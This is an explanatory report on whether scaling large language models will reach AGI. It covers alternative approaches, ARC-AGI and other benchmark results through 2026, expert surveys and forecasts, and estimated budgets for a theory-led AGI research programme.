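Flapping Airplanes objects to the amount of data LLMs need. A person who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million by age twenty. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is roughly a trillion words, or about 7,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people also learn by looking and doing. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Convergent Research, suggests in *Transformer* that humans may be better only at learning the things that matter in human life.

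The company has said more about this goal than about how it plans to reach it, and outsiders have no benchmark result from it to assess. The closest public evidence comes from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), by Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford, who limited themselves to 200 million tokens of text and assumed computing power was plentiful. They trained larger models with strong safeguards against memorisation and combined the predictions of several. They estimate that this could match a standard recipe given about five times as much data.

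A fivefold gain is valuable but small compared with a factor of 7,000. The gain also came from ordinary language models, so the first improvements in data efficiency may help the scaling companies as much as their challengers.

### Unreasonable Labs: adding a graph of concepts

Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs compares an LLM to a very dense net, in which more data and parameters make the holes smaller but some always remain. His remedy is to give the LLM a graph of concepts that can grow after training. This approach is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules.

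In the company's published example, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The company says its platform proposed layers of scales like those on a butterfly's wing, and that the design worked. Journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and received designs that looked similar to their untrained eyes. Scientists have also published papers on butterfly-wing structures for decades, so the idea was probably already in the training data of ordinary LLMs.

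Neurosymbolic systems have done better in mathematics, where proof rules are precise. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in 2024, compared with 10 for the previous best program. A language model suggested extra points and lines, and a symbolic program deduced what followed from them. A year later, LLMs from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard on the full olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a separate symbolic program. To support Cao's claim, an experiment would have to produce an idea that an LLM alone could not, and it is hard to see how anyone would prove that an LLM could not have produced it.

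### Program search and very small networks

Chollet founded Ndea with Mike Knoop to combine neural networks with program search. He thinks LLMs mainly apply patterns they have learned, while general intelligence requires putting together a new procedure for a new problem. Program search does this by trying combinations of basic operations until one fits the examples.

The difficulty is the number of possible programs: with 100 basic operations, there are 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. If a trained network could narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, about 10 million programs would remain, few enough for a computer to check. Ndea is betting that networks can learn to do this. Most of the public evidence on the idea comes from ARC Prize, a contest that Ndea's founders also created.

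Other researchers have tried to get more reasoning from tiny networks. An LLM passes each token through a fixed number of layers and has to write out intermediate steps if a problem requires more computation. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has 27 million parameters, instead runs two small modules repeatedly, one updating slowly and the other quickly, and revises a whole answer each time.

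Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the Hierarchical Reasoning Model into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. Its single two-layer network keeps a draft answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. It solved 87% of very hard sudoku puzzles, compared with 55% for the earlier model.

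Neither model comes from a theory of intelligence. Jolicoeur-Martineau explicitly dropped the biological arguments that Wang and colleagues gave for their design, and the results improved.

### The ARC-AGI contest

Each puzzle in the first ARC-AGI set, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The player has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help much. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format with harder rules.

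The table gives scores that ARC Prize measured in 2025 on puzzles it keeps private.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 score and cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 score and cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 32%, $1.48 | 2%, $1.68 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 40%, $1.76 | 6.2%, $2.10 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Not disclosed | 65.7%, $0.51 | 9.9%, $0.73 |

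The small models did well for their size, but they cost more per puzzle than GPT-5 because their costs include training on the example grids of the test puzzles. GPT-5's price leaves out most of what OpenAI spent on training, but the trained model can do many other things, whereas the small models can do only the kind of puzzle they were trained on.

ARC Prize also investigated why the Hierarchical Reasoning Model worked. Its brain-inspired structure of two modules had attracted the most attention, but replacing them with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference to its score. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly revising the answer and from practising on altered versions of each puzzle, for example with the colours swapped. Training on other puzzles added only a little, so the model was learning each test puzzle more or less separately.

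ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model and third prize to *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu. Of the contest's entries, Liao and Gu's system is the closest to Solomonoff's theory of prediction. It starts untrained and looks for the shortest description of a single puzzle, including the missing grid. With only 76,000 parameters, it solved 20% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. That is much lower than GPT-5's score but impressive for a program that was trained on no other puzzles, and it shows that the theory can guide a working design on a narrow problem.

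The contest's results favoured language models. The winning team in 2025, NVARC, solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about $0.20 a puzzle. It mainly used a small language model that it trained further on each test puzzle, with help from a version of the Tiny Recursive Model. For a few weeks, this specialised system was better and cheaper than most large commercial models. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, and later LLMs scored higher.

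ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. The score also depends on how many actions the player uses, so a player who tries everything scores poorly.

In an August 2025 preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, a small network that learned by trial and error which actions changed the screen won with 12.58%, ahead of entries based on LLMs. The full benchmark has different games, so its scores are not comparable with the preview's, but LLMs did extremely badly on it at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. After studying 160 attempts, ARC Prize found that the models often identified the effect of a single action correctly but drew the wrong conclusions from it about how the game worked.

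Part of the problem was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these changes.

GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score and the total cost of each test at several levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness, which is neutral testing software, carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning. Costs in the table are rounded to the nearest $100.

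| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning made the tests cheaper with the standard harness, because Astra needed fewer actions to finish each game. The adapter mattered even more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a factor of eight.

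Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This weakens the claim that LLMs cannot learn an unfamiliar task efficiently, at least when the task is short and has fixed rules. It is weaker evidence about how much experience they need overall, because Astra could draw on everything it had learned in training, and outsiders don't know how much of that resembled the games. People still use far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity on each game.

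A ranking by score also doesn't account for differences in resources. ARC Prize runs purpose-built systems under strict computing limits, while OpenAI could spend as much as it liked on training Astra. A small system that loses to Astra may be based on a better idea but have a thousandth of the resources. Supporters of that idea would still have to show that the system's score rises when it is given more resources.

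### How LLMs absorbed their rivals' ideas

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of an alternative that LLM developers have absorbed. DeepMind originally trained agents this way, by trial and error, and the approach seemed to have lost when ChatGPT succeeded. LLM developers then adopted it for programming and mathematics, where a right answer is as clear-cut as a win at chess.

LLM companies have not adopted all of Silver's proposal, because their models still start from human text, and Transformer notes that these models struggle to learn where no answer is clearly right. If Ineffable succeeded in open-ended work with no human examples, it would have done something that LLM companies have not yet done.

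Researchers have also combined program search with LLMs. A system by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, runner-up for the 2025 ARC Prize paper award, uses a language model to write candidate programs, run them on the example grids and revise them. The model then trains on its own attempts, including the failures, and becomes better at searching. The search finds the new procedure, using the language model for the intuition that Chollet wanted from a neural network. The system solved 52% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

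World models are a more disputed case, because LLMs may form them without anyone designing them in. In a 2022 experiment described by Transformer, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Although the model had never seen the board, its internal activity represented the positions of the pieces. But a model can also predict accurately with a badly distorted world model. In a later study, one learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, yet the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

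Astra did something closer to what Ndea and Unreasonable Labs have proposed. In unfamiliar games, it wrote down the rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its moves. ARC Prize calls these compact symbolic world models. A separate symbolic component might still be more reliable or need less computing power, but a company that sells one now has to beat an LLM that can improvise its own.

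The borrowing also goes the other way. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to an LLM, and the combined model achieved some of the best results for its size at answering questions about videos, although the encoder had learned without any text. A future system could use JEPA to see, reinforcement learning to improve and a language model to reason and talk, which would make it hard to say which approach had succeeded.

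Language models have so far not met Sutton's central demand. The adapter that raised Astra's score keeps Astra's reasoning available during a game, but that reasoning does not change Astra's parameters.

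## How strong is the evidence that scaling will fall short?

The technical arguments behind researchers' doubts that scaling will reach AGI are more useful than the 2025 survey that skeptics often cite, because readers can check the arguments against what LLMs have done since. In that survey, 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling would succeed, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

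### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a survey for a report on the future of the field. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

AAAI opened the survey to its whole community rather than drawing a random sample, and 475 people responded. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. People at the companies that train the largest models were therefore probably a small part of the sample.

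Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the reasoning questions, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% is a share of the people who answered the AGI questions, though news reports such as TechSpot's treat it as a share of all 475 respondents. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning questions, the 76% would be about 200 out of 260 people.

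The question is also ambiguous. "Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, and "scaling up" may or may not include new training methods. A researcher who expects AGI to come from an LLM with one added idea could have answered "unlikely", as could one who thinks LLMs are a dead end, so the 76% doesn't measure support for abandoning LLMs.

Work on the report ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when developers had only begun to release models trained to reason at length. Later results contradict TechSpot's claim at the time that the performance of leading models had plateaued. About 62% of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would require AI techniques that were at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Within months of the report, however, LLMs reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad without a separate symbolic program. Olympiad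 problems are only one kind of reasoning, but the result is a reason to trust the respondents' view of LLMs' limits a little less.

Newer surveys don't seem to have repeated the question. CFR, the US Council on Foreign Relations, asked 350 experts who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. About 46% expected only a few actors to have that ability, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. CFR thinks the first group expects scaling laws to hold and the second expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper, but the question wasn't about scaling. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, which they could want whether or not they think scaling leads to AGI.

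### LeCun: planning and the physical world

LeCun has said for years that scaling LLMs will not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In his view, a system can plan only if it can predict the consequences of its actions, and text is a poor source for learning this because writers leave out what everyone already knows. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI makes the related argument that a system that only reads or watches tends to learn correlations, while one that acts can test what causes what. The chapter adds that a body is not strictly necessary for this.

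LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a fixed chance e of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, the model has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake and less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. If it corrected 99% of its mistakes, its chance of completing 5,000 steps would be 95%. LLMs that write software already correct some of their mistakes by running tests on their code. How often a model fails at long tasks therefore depends on how often it detects its mistakes, which developers can improve.

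The argument about the physical world has held up better. Transformer points out that LLMs have been trained on a lot of writing about driving but still cannot drive a car. Advocates of scaling can reply that developers also train these models on images and video, or that AGI concerns intellectual work and does not require a robot.

An LLM that completed month-long projects without a separate world model would be evidence against LeCun's view of planning. A system built mainly on an LLM would have to do unfamiliar household jobs about as reliably as a person to be evidence against his view of the physical world.

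### Sutskever: a return to research

Sutskever says the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025, and he thinks research matters more again, partly because companies have already scaled so far. The main reason he gave in an interview with Patel was that LLMs generalise much worse than people.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career and thinks LLMs resemble the first. Giving a model more practice doesn't give it whatever allowed the second student to learn so quickly.

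Hassabis disagrees that scaling has reached its limit. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that Google still finds plenty of room to improve existing designs and data. Both men run companies that depend on their being right. *Transformer* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon and calls the belief that it will a hunch.

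Sutskever's argument would be weaker if training a model on mathematics and programming led to similar improvement in work it had not been trained on, such as managing a project. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence that this happens, but they are not conclusive.

### Byrnes: imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, argues more specifically that pretraining does not give an LLM the ability to learn continually. Pretraining teaches it to imitate text by people, who keep learning throughout their lives, but he argues that a system does not gain a learner's ability to learn by imitating the learner.

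AlphaZero illustrates the problem. Suppose engineers train a second network to imitate AlphaZero's moves in its first million games, then freeze the network's parameters. To imitate AlphaZero's ten-millionth game, the network would have to play as AlphaZero does after nine million more games of training. AlphaZero changed its parameters many times during those games. The frozen network would have to work out the effect of all those changes while choosing a move, which means running AlphaZero's learning algorithm inside itself. It would have far too little computing power per move, and imitation gives it no obvious way to discover the algorithm.

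By the same reasoning, an LLM can reproduce what people knew when they wrote its training text, but not the years of learning that would take them into a field that does not exist yet.

Defenders of scaling can reply that frozen LLMs already learn something from the examples in a prompt, so the question is how much they can learn this way and whether they can build on it. Reinforcement learning also goes beyond imitation, because a model can find solutions that nobody wrote down. And developers could keep updating a model by collecting its experience every week, turning it into exercises and training a new version. This would be clumsy and expensive, but it might work well enough.

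Nobody has shown that repeatedly retraining an LLM would work for years without people choosing the exercises. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues found that neural networks can lose their ability to learn, which is a reason for doubt. But their fix was a small change, so solving the problem may not require abandoning LLMs.

One could test Byrnes's argument by giving an LLM a new job for six months, then giving all its notes to a fresh copy of the original model. If the experienced system did much better than the fresh copy, and no one had prepared training material for it, it would have learned something lasting that it could not write down.

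### Limits of data and cost

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or roughly 46,000 times the training compute of Chinchilla. Developers who train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends will run out sooner.

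Hassabis acknowledges some truth in the worry about the supply of human text, but developers can have models write new training text or generate their own experience by solving problems. If a new generation of LLMs used no additional human text and still improved as much as earlier ones, that would show that the supply of human text was not the limit.

Reinforcement learning is also expensive to scale. OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1, its first reasoning model, showed that about 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics exam from roughly 33% to 66%. About 100 times more computation while answering raised it from roughly 20% to 80%. Developers could afford to increase reinforcement learning this much because they had been using so little of it. The table sets the cost of pretraining at 1.

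| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

In July 2025 xAI published a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row. If other developers have also reached it, the next tenfold increase will be much more expensive than the earlier ones.

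Progress doesn't have to slow down by the same amount, since a better training method can get more from the same computing power. The cost argument would be weaker if models kept improving as quickly while total training costs rose only slowly. Outsiders can't check this properly because developers keep most of their training costs secret.

Some claims of diminishing returns come from the choice of test. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) projects that accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for LLMs, will level off near 95%, and concludes that scaling alone is no longer the path to AGI. But scores on any exam have to level off as they approach 100%. The paper also uses a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI, although a model could reach that score without being able to learn a new job.

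Hassabis makes the claim more carefully. He says scaling still delivers results, though somewhat smaller ones than at first, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

### The measured record to late 2026

If scaling were running out, the best models would probably improve more slowly. One measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that models can be compared even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. Another is the 50% time horizon, measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

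The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and later reports of METR's results.

| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
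| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The Epoch index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before o1 and by about 25 points in the 21 months after it. Progress therefore sped up after the AAAI survey. But the scale is arbitrary, so a point gained at 160 may not represent the same amount of ability as a point gained at 130. The index also misses anything that the benchmarks it combines all miss.

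METR's measurements show even faster growth. In its January 2026 data, the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours. Its figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore only a lower bound, and its data can't show whether the trend continued after that model. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in spring 2027. A reliable measurement far below that then would be the first good evidence of a slowdown.

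A 50% time horizon is also a poor measure of reliability. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the 12-hour tasks, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to challenge research mathematicians. When Epoch introduced that level in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on these in September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch now considers the level too easy to distinguish between the best models. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections alone could not explain such a large difference.

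These results are strong evidence that LLMs had not plateaued by 2025. Scaling may not have caused all of the improvement, since developers also changed their training methods and gave models better tools.

### What benchmarks cannot show

In nearly all these tests, a model starts each task with the same parameters, and the test ends when the task is finished. A model that forgot everything after each task could get a perfect score. The tests therefore don't measure whether a model would learn a new job over a year, which Byrnes and Sutton think LLMs cannot do.

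Benchmarks also need answers that someone can mark. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, and its author already knows that it has one. A researcher has to choose a question without knowing whether it is worth asking, give up on failing approaches and recognise an unexpected result. Other experts may need years to decide whether the work mattered. A benchmark that reduced this to a short task with an answer key would leave out much of what makes research difficult.

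Results on real research tasks may differ from results on benchmarks. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues against rapid self-improvement and interprets OpenAI's results on research tasks like these as flat.

The missing evidence favours neither side. LLMs could be worse at open-ended research than their scores suggest, or good at it before anyone has a reliable way to measure it. The reason for doubt is clearer for continual learning, which developers themselves say they have not solved. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes Hassabis describing current models as "kind of frozen" after release.

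### The odds that an idea is missing

Hassabis puts the odds that AGI needs one or two more big ideas at roughly even, but he leaned towards thinking it does when Kantrowitz interviewed him in January 2026. He expected those ideas to concern continual learning, memory, or long-term reasoning and planning. But he was sure that large models like today's would be a key component of AGI, and said the only question was whether it would need others. An investor who accepted his odds would have a reason to fund research into the missing ideas, but not necessarily to fund a company that wanted to replace LLMs.

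Demis Hassabis's AGI forecasts became much shorter during 2026. In January he expected AGI in five to ten years. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reports that a few months later he said 2030, give or take a year. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) reports that by October he expected it in two to three years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, accepts Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI, which includes the creativity to invent a new theory of physics, and thinks such AGI will not arrive this decade.

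Altman has said he would bet that there is a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that scaling is not enough. But Altman could believe both that a better architecture exists and that the current one would eventually reach AGI at a higher cost.

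His colleague Brockman is more optimistic about the current approach. He estimates that OpenAI is 70% to 80% of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, and expects to reach it within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, sees a clear possibility that progress will stall but considers it unlikely, as reported in Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*.

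Larger groups of forecasters disagree by decades.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 2061 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | January 2022 | 2055 |
| Metaculus | June 2025 | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 2026 | 2050 |

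The first four figures come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The last comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. In that report, a system counts as AGI only if it outperforms almost all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The figures vary partly because the groups were given different definitions.

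*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that small changes in wording can produce very different answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116.

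These surveys measure when respondents expect AGI, but not how they expect it to be built. Someone who expects it within three years probably expects it to build on today's LLMs, since a new design would have little time to mature. A forecast of 2050 leaves time for several new ideas, but it is also consistent with slow progress on LLMs.

### What counts as scaling

Much of the disagreement depends on whether "scaling" includes new training methods. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main steps towards modern LLMs, including neural networks in the 1950s, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and long written reasoning in 2024. It compares this history to an evolutionary tree and asks how far back the last common ancestor of LLMs and AGI will be. LeCun would put it at deep learning, before the transformer. If AGI needs only a new way of updating an LLM's parameters,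 the common ancestor could be a model on sale today.

The essay also notes that when an older method stopped using computing power efficiently, new methods allowed scaling to continue. Hassabis likewise counts innovation as part of scaling up. *Position* (2026) argues that scaling a single model faces a bottleneck and recommends systems of cooperating agents. Developers usually build such agents from LLMs, so the paper argues against scaling in the narrow sense but not against LLMs.

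The strength of the evidence changes with the definition.

| What "scaling" includes | Evidence that it will fall short of AGI |
|---|---|
| Larger models and more pretraining text | Fairly strong, because developers themselves have added other methods to make progress |
| Also reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and external notes, with parameters frozen after release | Mixed, because capabilities are still rising quickly but continual learning remains unsolved |
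| Also any new method or architecture that LLM companies adopt | Weak, because almost any success would count as scaling |

Critics of scaling often use the first definition and its defenders often use the third, so both can be right. The second definition is the most useful for deciding whether to fund an alternative, because it describes a particular kind of system that could fail. Even if that system failed, the companies that build LLMs could adopt the missing method, as they did with reinforcement learning.

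The arguments from LeCun, Sutskever and Byrnes also do not show that a new programme should start from a theory of intelligence. They identify abilities that LLMs seem to lack, such as learning quickly or continuing to learn, but a team could try to add those abilities by trial and error.

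## What would a dedicated programme cost?

A theory-led programme with 100 staff and 2,000 rented AI chips would cost about $850 million over ten years. Training the final system might add as little as $1.4 million if its method needed no more computation than a human brain, or $1.4 billion if it needed a thousand times as much. These figures depend on assumptions about staffing, pay and prices, which readers can replace with their own. The most detailed published budgets come from a researcher who wanted to run such a programme himself, so they are not authoritative either.

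### What proponents have asked for

Ben Goertzel, who founded the open-source AI project OpenCog, has published several budgets for building AGI from a design called CogPrime. CogPrime is theory-led because it rests on his own theory of mind, which holds that an intelligent system looks for patterns in itself and the world, especially patterns that show which actions will achieve its goals.

In *What would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) budgeted for 33 people at an average of $130,000 a year, including overheads. With hardware and an office, this came to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. The goal was an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character with the common sense of a small child. He thought the same work would cost $10 million to $13 million outside the United States and $35 million in Silicon Valley.

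Three years later, Goertzel (2013) proposed a larger team with a larger goal in *AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*, asking for 80 staff over eight years at a total of $80 million. The team would spend the first five years building a system with the general intelligence of a child aged three to five, and the next three turning it into a research scientist that could also attend and pass college classes. He assumed that each person would cost $100,000 a year and that 1,000 rented servers would cost about $300,000 a year, less than 4% of the cost of the staff.

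The estimated cost of the childlike system rose from $25 million in the first budget to about $45 million in the second, although the later version was also supposed to prove theorems and analyse genetic data. In an undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, Goertzel suggests that a few million dollars would pay for a toddler-level prototype and hundreds of millions for adult-level AGI. He estimates that either would take three to five years.

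Pay has risen since 2013. If each of the 80 people cost $500,000 a year, the staff alone would cost $320 million over eight years. A more serious weakness of the budgets is that Goertzel believed he already had the right design. He expected some difficult research problems but thought all of them were tractable. A programme that still needed to find its theory would also have to pay for work on theories that turned out to be wrong.

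Informal guesses go much higher. One participant in an online forum, thinking of the Apollo programme, suggested $1 billion to $100 billion over 5 to 20 years. That range is too wide to be much help in setting a budget.

### Ten years of research

The main costs of the research phase are people and the computing power for their experiments:

Annual cost = staff × cost per person + chips × 8,760 × hourly rent

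Renting one chip continuously at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year (8,760 hours). The table uses that price throughout. All the inputs are assumptions, and the cost per person includes pay, benefits, offices and administration.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Cost per person per year | $300,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Chips rented for experiments | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
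| Staff cost per year | $9 million | $50 million | $300 million |
| Chip cost per year | $3.5 million | $35 million | $350 million |
| Total over ten years | $125 million | $850 million | $6.5 billion |

The low case covers a large university group or a small institute. The middle case costs somewhat less than AMI Labs raised in a single funding round. The high case covers a programme that must compete with the large AI companies for well-known researchers and test its ideas at scale.

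In the middle case, every ten extra people add $50 million over the decade, and every thousand extra chips add $175 million. Computing prices could also change a great deal in that time. If chip rents fell by 20% a year, the middle case's chips would cost about $156 million instead of $350 million.

The estimate leaves out robots, custom chips and separate work on safety. The programme would need a custom chip only if its method ran badly on the chips that LLM companies use. That would add $30 million to $80 million at the prices Hooker reported in 2020. Adding 20% more staff to work on safety, at the same pay, would raise the middle case by $100 million.

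### The lifetime anchor

The final training run needs a separate estimate, because nobody knows what method the programme would be training. One approach is to ask how much computation a human brain does while growing up. Ajeya Cotra called this the lifetime anchor in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, explains how she arrived at it:

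1. A report by Joe Carlsmith gives a median estimate of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second to simulate a brain.
2. A person takes about 30 years to reach full adulthood, which is roughly 10⁹ seconds.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is less than twice the training compute of Chinchilla. To estimate the price, suppose a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

- 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 700,000 chip-hours.
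- At $2 an hour, that costs about $1.4 million.
- With 1,000 chips, it takes 29 days.

The middle case's experimental chips could do 25 runs of this size a year. Cotra priced one at about $10 million, using 2019 costs. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, used a rent of about $1 an hour for a slightly slower chip, which would put a lifetime of computation at about $0.9 million. The $1.4 million estimate therefore depends little on the choice of chip.

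Barak estimated the cost of the scaling route and got very different results. Assuming that training data must grow with model size, he started from $5 million for a model of about 100 billion parameters and estimated $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion. Chips and training methods have improved since 2022, so these figures are now mainly useful as a contrast. If a learning method as efficient as the brain exists and someone finds it, training will be one of the cheapest parts of the programme.

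### Engineering between the idea and the final run

Byrnes sees a more than 25% chance that the training would cost less than $10 million. His estimate assumes that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people will eventually work out what it is. He made these assumptions for the sake of argument and did not fully endorse them.

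He expects the programme to need as few as one or two full training runs, along with many smaller studies. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after working out its settings on smaller models. A disappointing run would not always be wasted, since engineers might be able to repair a partly trained system. Even ten full runs would cost only $14 million.

Engineering would add to the cost of the research. A researcher's first program for a new algorithm is usually slow and runs on a few chips, so engineers would have to rewrite it to run quickly on thousands. Byrnes compares this with deep learning, which took about seven years to get from a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 to a language model with over a billion parameters in 2019. He expects much of the software, equipment and expertise to carry over, and guesses that the engineering would take three to six years.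 At the middle case's spending rate, that would cost $255 million to $510 million. If the engineering had to wait until the ten years of research were over, the whole programme would cost $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion, before any allowance for failure.

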